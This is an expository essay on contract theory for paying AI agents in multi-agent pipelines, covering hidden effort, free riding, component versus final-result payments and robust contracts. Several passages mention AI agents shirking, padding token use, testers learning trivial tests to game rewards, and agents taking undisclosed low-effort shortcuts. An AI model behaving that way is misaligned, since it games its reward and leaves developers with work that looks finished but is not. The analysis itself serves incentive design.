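# Paying AI Agents by Component: Joint Effort, Hidden Work and the Gross Substitutes Condition

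## Team work under hidden effort

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay for work that the payer cannot watch. It usually deals with people, such as an employee, a salesman or a team of doctors. Computer scientists joined in during the 2000s (Feldman, 2025, *Combinatorial Contract Design*) and added the question of whether anyone can calculate the best contract. The newest papers apply the theory to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

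A developer might use two AI agents to produce a software release. One writes the code, and the other writes and runs tests to catch mistakes before customers do. The developer is the *principal*, the party that wants the project done and sets the payments. The coder and the tester are also *agents* in the economic sense, because each chooses its own effort and bears the cost of it. The principal can also be a program. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), it is a supervisor program that splits a task, hands out the pieces and assembles the answers.

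The developer can grade the code and the tests but cannot see how hard either agent worked, which economists call *hidden effort*. The resulting problem is called *moral hazard*: the principal enjoys the result while the agent bears the cost of the effort, so the agent has a reason to do less than the principal would like. The developer also cannot simply infer effort from the result. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which moderate effort produces the top outcome half the time and high effort produces it five times in six, but either can lead to a middling outcome.

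Hidden effort is a worse problem in teams. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks together. The total weight loaded in a day doesn't show how much each man lifted, so either can ease off and leave more of the work to the other. Bengt Holmström turned the point into a theorem about shared output in 1982, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) builds a game for language models on it. Setting pay for a coder and a tester is somewhat easier because code and tests can be graded separately, but each grade still measures output rather than effort.

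### What effort means for an AI agent

For a program, effort is any use of someone's resources that tends to improve the output. The simplest example is tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes and by which many providers bill. A model that reasons for longer uses more of them. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an effort setting, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what happened when the company changed the default. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered it from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and on April 7 Anthropic reversed the change. This was not hidden effort, because Anthropic had explained the new default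 inside the product, but it shows that effort can be adjusted and that more effort takes more time and tokens.

A vendor can also economise on the model itself. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the agent chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to use. Quality follows the curve q = M(1 − e^(−kx)), where x is the number of tokens, M is the best accuracy the model can reach and k is how fast it gets there. The first tokens raise accuracy a lot and the later ones very little. The buyer sees only q, and even a buyer who measures q perfectly cannot tell whether a mediocre answer came from a strong model using few tokens or a weak model using many.

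Agents also run checks for the sake of others. Malenfant's examples are verifying a claim, inspecting a plan and flagging a risk. These use tokens, time and compute, but the benefit often goes to another agent or to the system as a whole. In the pipeline, the coder might stop to tell the tester which part of the code it was least sure of.

Paying for tokens instead has two problems. First, the buyer cannot see how many tokens the agent used either, because the provider runs the model on its own hardware and reports the count itself. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the opportunity to overstate the count as a case of moral hazard in its own right. Second, even an accurate count measures length rather than how carefully the agent worked. Sreenivas and Larson note that an agent paid by the token gains from padding its answers and overthinking easy problems.

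### Paid vendors and trained agents

When the developer rents the coder and the tester from outside companies and pays those companies money, the companies respond to the payment at least as much as the programs do. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) acknowledge in *Teaming Up with AI* that their picture of an economically minded AI agent rests partly on conflating the agent with its provider. They write that most providers now charge by the token or by subscription. A few charge by result. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, charges $0.99 per outcome, for at most one outcome per conversation. One kind of outcome is a "resolution", which Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, defines by the absence of any further request for help after the agent's last answer. This usually means that the answer worked, but it can also mean that the customer gave up.

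In the other setting, the developer owns both agents and trains them by reinforcement learning. The agents attempt a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the models to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score serves as the payment instead of money, and the cost of effort is whatever the score subtracts for it, such as a deduction for each query.

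In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a code-writing model and a test-writing model side by side on 9,688 hard programming questions. The coder's reward rose with the share of tests its code passed. Half of the tester's reward depended on whether its tests were valid and half on how well they exposed defects in the code.

A developer that owns its agents can log every token they produce, but it cannot tell from the log whether 10,000 tokens went into careful work. Rauba and colleagues add three obstacles. Each agent works from material that the supervisor has never had in its context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. Nobody can easily determine how an agent works from its numerical weights. And the reasoning that an agent displays may differ from the reasoning that produced its answer. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports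 shirking by "lazy agents" in trained teams and traces it to how the training objective was constructed, not to the effort cost assumed in the economic models.

Two assumptions of contract theory fit vendors much better than they fit trained agents. The first is that paying the agent leaves the principal with less money. A vendor's payment comes out of the project's proceeds, whereas a training reward is a number that the developer can make as large as it likes. The second is *limited liability*, the rule that payments cannot be negative, so the principal cannot fine an agent for a bad result. Dütting and colleagues adopt the rule partly to exclude trivial but unrealistic contracts, such as selling the agent the whole project for a fee. Training rewards have no such limit. The method Wang and colleagues use compares each attempt with its group's average, so a below-average attempt in effect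 earns a penalty.

### What each agent adds

Whether a payment is large enough depends on what the agent's effort is worth to the project. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) gives a clear recent statement of the team model. Each agent either works or shirks. Agent i incurs an *effort cost* cᵢ if it works and no cost if it shirks. The *reward function* f(S) is the probability that the project succeeds when exactly the agents in the set S work. Success is worth 1 to the principal, so f(S) is also the project's expected value. If nobody works, f is zero, and adding a worker never lowers it.

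An agent's *marginal contribution*, written f(i | S), is the amount by which f rises when agent i joins the agents in S. A model in which each agent either works or shirks is cruder than one in which it chooses how many tokens to use, but it still produces most of the incentive problems.

Contributions are *additive* when each agent adds the same amount whatever the others do. For example, the contributions of two coding agents are nearly additive when they write separate plug-ins, each sold on its own.

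Agents are *substitutes* when each adds less if the others work. Suppose the coder can prevent a certain kind of error by rereading its code, and the tester can catch the same errors later. Careful work by either one then leaves little for the other to add.

Agents are *complements* when each adds more if the others work. Suppose the same coder and tester now work under a rule that no change is released until a test has confirmed it. A repair without a test is then not released, and a test without a repair has nothing to confirm. Whether agents are complements therefore depends on the project and its rules, which a developer can change without changing either agent. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen make a related distinction between adding and multiplying the quality of a pipeline's stages. If the qualities are multiplied, one worthless stage makes the whole pipeline worthless.

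### Three questions about a contract

A developer writing a contract for the coder and the tester faces three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

A *component payment* depends only on the measured output of the agent's own subtask. For example, the coder earns a bonus if its code passes a fixed set of acceptance checks, and the tester earns one if it finds enough of the faults that the developer planted. A *final-result payment* depends on the outcome of the whole project, such as whether the release runs for a month without a serious failure. Its most common form is the *linear contract*, which pays an agent a fixed share α of the project's reward.

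Real schemes often don't separate the agents' contributions so cleanly. In Code-A1 each model has its own score, but the tester's score depends on how good the coder is, because strong code has fewer defects to expose. A component score can also reward the wrong behavior. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a tester rewarded for tests that all correct programs pass learns to write trivial ones. Developers who train teams have not settled on one kind of reward. Of the 84 works that Zhang (2026) collected and tagged in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, ten use a reward shared by the team, four use individual rewards and fifteen use some hybrid.

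In a *pure Nash equilibrium*, each agent either works or shirks, without choosing at random, and none can gain by changing its choice alone. Suppose the developer promises agent i a share αᵢ of the project's value. If the agent works, it expects αᵢ times the chance of success, minus its cost cᵢ. If it shirks, it avoids the cost and still collects its share whenever the others succeed without it, which economists call free riding. It therefore works only if αᵢ times its marginal contribution, the amount its work adds to the chance of success, is at least cᵢ. The smallest share that can induce it to work is cᵢ divided by that marginal contribution.

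An invented example shows how much the denominator matters. Suppose effort costs each agent 0.1 and the project succeeds with probability 0.8 when both work.

| Contributions | Success if one works | What the second adds | Smallest share for each | Developer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Substitutes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Complements | 0.1 | 0.7 | about 0.14 | about 0.57 |

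With substitutes, the developer must pay out the entire value of the project to keep both agents working. The developer would do better to pay one agent a sixth of the value, let the other idle, and keep 0.5. With complements the shares are small, but at those same shares neither agent working is also an equilibrium, since a lone worker raises the chance of success by only 0.1 and receives a seventh of that gain. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) notes that every linear contract has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, but this does not guarantee that the agents will play the one the developer intended.

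A component payment is simpler to calculate because it doesn't depend on what the tester does. If effort costs the coder 0.1 and raises its chance of passing its acceptance checks from 0.5 to 0.9, a bonus of 0.25 for passing covers that cost, since 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

*Can anyone compute the best contract?* The formula above gives the cheapest shares on the final result once the developer has decided which agents should work, but that decision is the hard part. Feldman and colleagues write the developer's profit from a set S as f(S) times the fraction left after the agents in S have taken their shares, and the developer wants the set with the highest profit. With two agents there are only four sets, few enough to check by hand, but with thirty there are more than a billion. Whether there is a shortcut depends on the shape of f. The gross substitutes condition, which is stricter than diminishing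 marginal contributions, came into contract design as a way to get one.

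## The case for paying each component on its own output

When every agent's pay depends on one shared result, adding an agent can change the share that each of the others needs. If the developer can score each agent's output separately, it can work out each agent's pay independently.

### The smallest bonus that induces effort

Suppose an agent's subtask succeeds with probability p if the agent works and with a lower probability q if it shirks, whatever the other agents do. Working costs the agent c. The developer pays a bonus b if the subtask succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent that works expects bp − c, and one that shirks expects bq. Working is at least as good when b(p − q) ≥ c, so the smallest bonus that induces effort is

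b = c/(p − q).

At exactly this bonus the agent is indifferent, and the models assume that it then works. Any slightly larger bonus settles the matter.

The developer pays the bonus with probability p, so the bonus has an expected cost of cp/(p − q). This exceeds c by cq/(p − q), which equals bq, the agent's expected pay from shirking. Economists call this excess a rent. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, trace it to limited liability. For the coder in the earlier example, with c = 0.1, p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and a bonus of 0.25, expected pay is 0.225, of which 0.125 is rent. If fines were possible, the developer could pay 0.125 for a pass and charge 0.125 for a failure. The coder would then expect 0.1 from working and nothing from shirking, and the rent would disappear.

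Without fines, the developer can still reduce the rent by writing acceptance checks that careless code rarely passes. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.1 while p stayed at 0.9, the bonus would halve and the rent would drop to 0.0125.

The coder's chance of passing its checks depends only on its own work, so working is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the coder's best choice whether the tester works, shirks or crashes. Component payments slightly above the minimum therefore prevent both agents from ending up idle, which could happen when two complementary agents each earned a share of the final result.

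### Two agents fixing the same bug

Two agents try independent ways of fixing one bug, and the project succeeds if either fix works. Each fix works with probability p = 0.5 if its agent makes an effort and q = 0 if it doesn't, and effort costs c = 0.2. Each agent earns a bonus of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if its own fix works. An agent that makes an effort therefore expects a bonus of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which just covers its cost.

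Both fixes fail together a quarter of the time, so the project succeeds with probability 0.75. Total expected pay is 0.4, and the developer keeps 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35. No contract could give the developer more, because the two efforts together cost 0.4 and neither agent would work for less than its cost. Using only one agent would leave the developer with 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

These agents are substitutes, since the second adds only 0.25 to the 0.5 that the first achieves alone. When each is paid on its own output, this overlap makes the second agent less valuable but doesn't raise either agent's bonus. Paying them shares of the final result large enough to keep both working would take 1.6 times the project's value.

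### The informativeness principle

There is a general reason for using component scores. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when a principal who already pays on one measure can write a better contract by adding a second. His answer, now called the *informativeness principle*, is that the second measure is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort that the first does not. Write x for the first measure, y for the second and a for the effort. Then y has no value when the probabilities factor as

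Pr(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

because effort enters only through h, and h does not involve y. Statisticians would say that x is a sufficient statistic for effort.

In Holmström's example, a repairman's machine can break down because of a part he maintains or one he cannot control. A contract based only on how long the machine ran pays him the same whichever part failed. If the owner can find out which part it was, a better contract pays the repairman more when the failure was outside his control.

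In the bug-fixing example, the project's success shows that at least one fix worked, but not which one. The separate scores show which fixes worked. They also determine the final result, so a developer who has both scores learns nothing more from it. Since the two fixes succeed or fail independently, the second agent's score gives no information about the first agent's effort.

Fleckinger and colleagues measure how useful an outcome is as a basis for paying an agent. They take the probability of the outcome if the agent works, subtract its probability if the agent shirks, and divide the difference by the first probability. The cheapest contract pays only on outcomes where this ratio is highest. The ratio is (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = 1, the highest possible value, for the success of an agent's own fix, and one third for the success of the project when the other agent works.

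The principle is weaker here because Holmström assumed an agent who dislikes risk and would want compensation if its pay also depended on somebody else's luck. The agents in this section care only about expected pay, so a little irrelevant noise costs the developer nothing, and paying each agent on its own score is as good as any alternative but not strictly better. Limited liability also weakens the principle. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that even an informative measure can be worthless if it only distinguishes between outcomes for which the agent already gets nothing. For example, if a coder earns zero when its code fails and the developer cannot fine it, a log showing whether the failure was due to carelessness or bad luck is no use for setting its pay.

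### Choosing how much effort to buy

The developer still has to decide which agents should work, and how hard, when the project's value depends on all their outputs together. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) studies this problem. In its model, each agent picks one of several actions, each with its own cost. The action determines the probability of each of the agent's own possible outcomes, such as the number of products a salesperson sells. The principal sees every agent's outcome separately, and its reward can depend on all of them jointly.

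They observe that the principal loses nothing by paying each agent on its own outcome alone, so the problem splits into two steps. The principal first calculates, for every agent and every action, the smallest expected payment that makes the action that agent's best choice. With two actions and a pass-or-fail outcome, the payment for effort is the cp/(p − q) derived above. The principal then picks one action for each agent to maximise the expected reward minus the sum of those payments.

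The second step can be very hard, depending on the reward. Castiglioni and colleagues define two classes of reward. If a reward is *DR-submodular* (it has diminishing returns), a given improvement in the outputs is worth less when the outputs are already good. If it is *IR-supermodular* (it has increasing returns), the same improvement is worth more. These classes resemble substitutes and complements, but they describe how the reward depends on the measured outputs rather than on which agents are working.

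With increasing returns, the general problem is NP-hard even to approximate within any constant factor, which means a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. But a fast, exact algorithm exists if each agent's costlier actions make better outcomes more likely, a condition called *first-order stochastic dominance*. An agent that either works or shirks, and whose output either passes or fails, satisfies this condition whenever working makes a pass more likely (p > q). A developer with separate scores and increasing returns can then find the best team efficiently. The condition would fail for an agent whose output got worse when it used more tokens.

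Diminishing returns are less forgiving. For n agents, Castiglioni and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee a profit much better than 1/n of the best one. They do have a fast approximation algorithm, but it offers a different sort of guarantee. If the best contract brings an expected reward R and costs an expected payment P, the algorithm finds, with high probability, a contract with a profit of at least

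(1 − 1/e)R − P,

less an error that the user can make as small as desired. The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, and it reduces the reward but not the payments. In the bug-fixing example, where R is 0.75 and P is 0.4, it would guarantee a profit of only about 0.07 when 0.35 is possible. (With two agents, of course, the developer can simply check all four combinations.) If payments take more than 63% of the reward, the guaranteed profit is negative. Separate scores therefore stop the agents' incentives from interfering with one another, but choosing the best team from many overlapping agents remains hard.

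### Private costs, equal rates and fixed budgets

To use the bonus formula, the developer has to know c, p and q, but an outside vendor probably knows its own costs and abilities better. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) lets agents keep both private. It assumes that a task never succeeds without effort, so the smallest bonus that motivates effort is c/p. For a single task, an agent's incentives depend only on that ratio. A vendor with a cost of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.5 needs the same bonus, 0.2, as one with a cost of 0.18 and a success rate of 0.9, though the developer would much rather have the second. Because only the ratio matters to the agent, the best rule for choosing and paying a vendor can be computed efficiently. With several tasks, there may be no best rule, only rules that come ever closer to a limit.

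The formula also gives different bonuses to agents that succeed equally often. *Anonymous Contracts* (Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that each succeed half the time, one at a cost of 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Tailored bonuses would be 0.2 and 0.02. A developer that offered one rate for all accepted work would have to set it at 0.2 to attract both agents. If each success is worth 1, the developer's expected profit would fall from 0.89 to 0.80.

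The loss can be much bigger when agents' success rates differ widely. Brüstle and colleagues show that, without fines, the best contract that ignores agents' identities can fall short of the full surplus by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest success rates. A single posted rate comes close to that limit, and it also leads to exactly one equilibrium. If the bonus varies with the number of agents that succeed, there can be several equilibria, and the profit gap between the best and worst has no upper bound.

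Fixed budgets are a more serious exception to the case for component payments. *Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) considers a budget that is worthless to the principal if unspent, as compute credits are when they are about to expire. Each agent chooses its own probability of success, and a higher probability takes more effort. When the budget is too small to make even one agent succeed for certain, every optimal contract pays out the entire budget to the successful agents if at least one succeeds. A fixed bonus per success is then never optimal, because it leaves some of the budget unspent whenever an agent fails.

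Suppose two agents are paid from a budget of 1, and each incurs a cost of p² to succeed with probability p. Fixed bonuses can be at most 0.5 each, since both agents might succeed, and each agent then chooses p = 0.25. If instead an agent that succeeds alone receives the whole budget and two successful agents split it, each chooses p = 0.4. A *Luce contract* generalises this rule by dividing the budget among the successful agents according to assigned weights and, if necessary, a priority order. Some Luce contract is always optimal in this setting.

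The exception holds only when the principal has no other use for the money. If the principal can keep what it doesn't spend, a Luce contract has the same expected cost as fixed bonuses that induce the same effort, and it only makes the total payment less variable. With a large enough budget, fixed bonuses can induce any effort the principal wants.

A developer can also approach agents one at a time and see each result before making the next offer. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach under a budget that total payments cannot exceed. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even when agents only work or shirk, outputs only pass or fail, and values add up. If agents that shirk always produce a worthless result, a policy that bases each agent's contract on that agent's own characteristics achieves at least a sixth of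 the best possible value. If shirkers sometimes succeed, such contracts can do arbitrarily badly, even with identical agents.

### What the scores have to measure

The argument for component payments assumes that each score clearly reflects the agent's own effort. If careless code passed the coder's checks 85% of the time and careful code 90%, the bonus would have to be 0.1/0.05 = 2. The expected payment would be 1.8, more than the project's total value of 1.

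A score can also respond strongly to the wrong kind of effort. Holmström (2016), who proved the informativeness principle, recalled the Wells Fargo scandal in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. Strong but misaligned incentives led some of the bank's managers to sell phony accounts to increase their bonuses. He concluded that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives for their own staff and sometimes do without performance pay. His warning applies to a developer whose tests can be passed without doing the work, but it has less force where the tests are hard to game.

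The next assumption is that the agents' scores are independent. If two agents run on the same unreliable test server, the developer may learn something about one from the other's score, because a failure is more excusable when the other agent failed too. Fleckinger and colleagues show that when scores tend to rise and fall together, the cheapest contract rewards an agent for succeeding when its peer fails. When scores tend to move in opposite directions, the cheapest contract uses a joint bonus instead.

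The saving can be large. Suppose two agents each have the coder's numbers, a cost of 0.1 and success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and the shared server raises the probability that both pass by 0.04 without changing either agent's own success rate. Paying an agent only when it passes and the other fails would cut its expected pay from 0.225 to 0.125. But the bonus would have to rise from 0.25 to 2.5, the developer would pay it only 5% of the time, and each agent would gain from the other's failure. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1981) found that competition between agents is useful only for extracting information, so there is no reason to introduce it if the scores are independent.

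Independence also fails if one agent's work changes another's score. Fleckinger and colleagues find that joint pay is cheapest when one agent's effort raises the other's score, and that relative pay is cheapest when it lowers the other's score. The second case applies to the tester in Code-A1.

Finally, the scores have to cover everything valuable the agents can do for the project. A coder that earns its bonus by passing its own checks has no reason to spend tokens warning the tester about weak spots.

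## The case for paying every agent on the final result

A share of the final result gives the coder a reason to send the tester that warning. If the warning makes the release more likely to run for a month without a serious failure, it raises the coder's expected pay, even if the developer never thought of scoring warnings. The main attraction of final-result payments is that they reward anything an agent does to improve the result the developer wants, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

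The final result is also often the only thing a principal can measure reliably, because component figures tend to come from those who benefit from them. Holmström ran into this problem as a young planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, before he became an economist. He had to collect data from its factories for a model to guide management's investment decisions. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers would get them the resources they were after, and they often disputed the data where factories depended on one another. He eventually recommended that the company drop the project.

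A final measure can be faulty too. Intercom's "resolutions", for example, can include customers who gave up. But a developer who pays on the final result has only one measure to get right, instead of one for every agent. The drawback is that all the agents have to share that measure.

### Why dividing the output weakens effort

Holmström's 1982 theorem concerns a team that divides its entire output among its members, as a partnership does. Each of n agents chooses an effort aᵢ at a private cost vᵢ(aᵢ), and the output x rises with everyone's effort. Nobody can observe individual effort, so agent i's pay, sᵢ(x), can depend only on x. The payments add up to x.

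Efficient effort maximises output minus the total cost of effort. At that point, a little more effort from agent i adds exactly as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Agent i, however, maximises its own pay minus its own cost, so it stops where

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Here sᵢ′(x) is the fraction of any extra output that goes to agent i. Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every agent, which means that each agent must receive all of any extra output. But the payments add up to x, so these fractions add up to 1 and cannot all equal 1 when there are two or more agents.

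The loss can be large. If output is the sum of the agents' efforts and an effort of a costs an agent a²/2, each agent should choose an effort of 1. Two agents could then produce 2 at a total cost of 1. If they split the output equally, each keeps only half of what it adds and chooses an effort of 0.5, so the surplus falls from 1 to 0.75. Ten agents splitting the output equally would each choose 0.1. Together they would produce only as much as one agent working for itself, and the surplus would be 0.95 out of a possible 5.

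This argument relies on slopes, so it doesn't cover pay rules with sudden jumps. Holmström showed that those can't do better. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a tiny amount ε. Any one of the agents could have caused this by slacking, and nobody can tell which. To deter all of them, the rule has to cut each agent's pay by at least as much as that agent would have saved by slacking. Near the efficient point this saving is about ε for everyone, because the last bit of effort costs what it adds to output. Total pay must therefore fall by about nε, which is impossible with more than one agent because total pay equals output, and output has fallen by only ε.

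### An owner who keeps the difference

The problem goes away if the payments don't have to add up to the output. In the two-agent example, an outside owner could promise each agent 0.6 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short. An agent that expects the other to work then gains 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 by working and nothing by slacking, because output falls short if either agent slacks.

Somebody has to take the output that the agents forfeit. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, doubts that a team without an owner would throw away an output of 99 because the target was 100. The agents would be better off sharing it, and if they all know this, the threat to discard it is not credible. Holmström concluded that firms in which ownership and labor are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships.

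The scheme is fragile even with an owner. If one agent does nothing, the other would have to put in an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn its 0.6, so it is also an equilibrium for both to do nothing. The scheme also depends on everyone being sure of hitting the target. Rasmusen points out that free riding returns if output depends partly on luck, or if the agents don't know exactly where the target is, because a little slacking then only slightly lowers the chance of being paid. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) showed that such a contract doesn't generally produce efficient effort when agents dislike risk. For teams that must divide their whole output, he proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all the agents but one when the outcome is low.

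A developer who collects the value of the release, pays the agents part of it and keeps the rest is already the outside owner, so the agents' shares don't have to add up to one. Holmström's theorem therefore doesn't rule out good final-result contracts for AI agents. Their cost still matters, because the developer can make a share as large as it needs to but pays for it out of its own profit, and can't recover any of the money without fines or entry fees.

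### The smallest share that makes an agent work

The cost is easy to calculate in the simpler model, where each agent either works or shirks and success is worth 1 to the developer. Since the project either succeeds or fails, the contract needs only one number for each agent i, the share αᵢ it receives if the project succeeds. Paying agents for failure as well would cost the developer money and weaken their incentive to succeed.

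Write S∖i for the team S without agent i. The smallest share that makes agent i work alongside the rest of the team is, as before, its cost divided by its marginal contribution:

αᵢ = cᵢ / f(i | S∖i).

The developer's expected profit from the team is therefore

g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ / f(i | S∖i)) · f(S),

where the sum runs over the agents in S. *Multi-Agent Contracts* takes this formula as its starting point.

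At the smallest share, agent i is indifferent between working and shirking, so its expected pay is

αᵢ f(S) = cᵢ + αᵢ f(S∖i).

The first term covers the agent's cost of effort. The second is the amount the agent could collect by free riding, or doing nothing while the others worked, and the developer has to pay this in addition to the first.

### The two bug-fixers again

With two independent fixes for the same bug, the second agent raises the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.75. Since effort costs 0.2, each agent needs a share of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 if both are to work. The shares add up to 1.6, and the developer's profit is

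(1 − 1.6) × 0.75 = −0.45.

If the developer pays only one agent, it must give that agent a share of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a profit of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This is the most the developer can earn with final-result payments, compared with 0.35 when it pays both agents for their own fixes.

When both agents work, each expects to be paid 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Only 0.2 of this covers the cost of its effort. It could expect the other 0.4 without working, because its colleague's fix works half the time and the agent would then be paid 0.8. Together, the two agents expect 1.2, which is more than the 0.75 the project is worth.

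The agents also make each other more expensive. Either would work for a share of 0.4 if it were alone, but if the other is also working, it adds half as much and needs twice the share. More generally, according to *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), when a principal gets one agent to work harder, agents whose efforts complement that agent's have more reason to work, while agents whose efforts substitute for it have more reason to free-ride. The principal can therefore do better by treating identical agents differently, as when the developer gives one bug-fixer 0.4 and the other nothing. Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, finds a milder version, in which unequal rewards turn one of several identical agents into a leader who overworks while the others underwork.

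Free riding also limits how big a team of substitutes can get. *Multi-Agent Contracts* shows that the most profitable team always satisfies

Σ √cᵢ ≤ √f(S).

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the shares add up to at most 1 and the marginal contributions of substitutes add up to at most f(S). For n agents with the same cost c, n²c therefore cannot exceed 1. If each agent's effort costs 0.01, the developer can afford at most ten agents, even though their total cost is only 0.1. The two bug-fixers fail the test because 2√0.2, about 0.89, is greater than √0.75, about 0.87.

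None of this applies when every agent is indispensable. If the project always fails without agent i, then f(S∖i) is zero and the agent has nothing to free-ride on, so the developer pays only for effort. *Combinatorial agency* (2012) studies a principal who observes only the team's outcome. Consistent with this, it finds that the benefit of monitoring effort depends crucially on the technology, with perfect substitutes and perfect complements at the two extremes.

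### Shortcuts the developer doesn't know about

So far we have assumed that the developer knows everything an agent might do. In practice, an AI agent may find a low-effort way of working that the developer never considered. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) studies a principal who knows only some of the agents' possible actions, while the agents know all of them. The principal judges a contract by the profit it guarantees, whatever other actions the agents can take. By this test, paying every agent on the final result does better than other contracts, even if the principal has good measures of individual performance.

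Dai and Toikka begin with a tournament in which the agent with the higher output wins a bonus, and the two agents split it if they tie. Each agent might be able to get ahead at the other's expense without any effort, such as by refusing to help or taking credit for the other's work. If both do this, they may tie with zero output, and the principal must still pay the bonus.

The same thing can happen under any contract that lets one agent prefer an outcome that another agent likes less. For every such contract, Dai and Toikka construct possible hidden actions that leave the principal with no better a guarantee than if it offered no pay. Component payments fall into this group because the coder would rather have its own checks pass and the tester fail, while the tester would rather have the reverse. To avoid the problem, all the agents' pay has to rise and fall together in fixed proportions.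 If the principal also wants to prevent the agents from gaining at its expense, their pay has to move in proportion to the project's value too, so the best contract gives each agent a fixed share. Dai and Toikka offer this as a reason partnerships so often split the profits, even when they could measure what each partner did.

The guarantee is expensive, though. An agent with a share of 0.25 that can avoid an effort cost of 0.1 will accept any shortcut that lowers the project's expected value by less than 0.4, because the others bear most of the loss. In general, an effortless shortcut can destroy up to cᵢ/αᵢ of value before agent i turns it down, and in the worst case every agent finds one. The shares that limit the damage best are proportional to the square roots of the agents' costs. With those shares, a positive guarantee is possible only if some known way of working produces an expected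 value greater than

(Σ √cᵢ)²,

the same quantity that limited the size of a team of substitutes.

For the complementary agents in the first section's table, who each had a cost of 0.1 and together succeeded with probability 0.8, this quantity is 0.4. That is less than 0.8, so the developer can guarantee itself a profit. But it would have to offer each agent a share of about 0.35 instead of 0.14, and the guaranteed profit would be about 0.07, compared with the roughly 0.57 it could expect if it knew the agents had no other options. For the two bug-fixers the quantity is 0.8, more than the 0.75 they can produce, so the developer cannot guarantee itself a profit by hiring both.

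This argument deserves less weight when the developer can rule out some of the ways agents might affect each other's work. Dai and Toikka's principal treats every game as possible, including ones in which an agent can ruin a colleague's output without giving anything up. That fear is reasonable if the coder and the tester can edit each other's files, but much less so if they run on separate machines and the developer scores them with separate programs.

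### Linking the pay of agents who cannot affect each other

In Kambhampati (2024), *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, the principal can score each agent separately and knows that no agent can affect another's output. A colleague's score then carries no information about an agent's effort, so under the informativeness principle, the agent's pay should not depend on it. Kambhampati shows that the principal should still use the colleague's score if the agents may have shortcuts the principal doesn't know about.

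In his example, an agent that works always succeeds, and its effort costs 0.25. If the developer pays it 0.5 when its component succeeds, it gains 0.25 by working. The worst shortcut for the developer takes no effort and succeeds just over half the time, which is barely enough to tempt the agent. Success is worth 1 to the developer, who therefore gets about 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 from each agent.

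Now suppose the developer pays each agent 0.5 only if both succeed. An agent whose colleague works faces the same choice as before, so a shortcut must be just as good to tempt it. But if both agents take the shortcut, which is the situation the developer was worried about, both succeed only about a quarter of the time. Each agent's expected pay therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the developer's profit per agent rises to 0.375.

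Joint pay brings some free riding back. With a component payment of 0.5, no agent would take a shortcut that succeeded 40% of the time. With the joint payment, both agents working is still an equilibrium, but both taking the shortcut is one too, because an agent whose colleague will probably fail has little to gain from succeeding. If there are many shortcuts, each agent's slacking can lead the other to choose a slightly lazier one. Kambhampati addresses this by starting from a more generous component payment and then tying part of it to the colleagues' results. He proves that some contract of this form never guarantees less than the best component payments, and guarantees strictly more if the agents play the equilibrium that the principal prefers.

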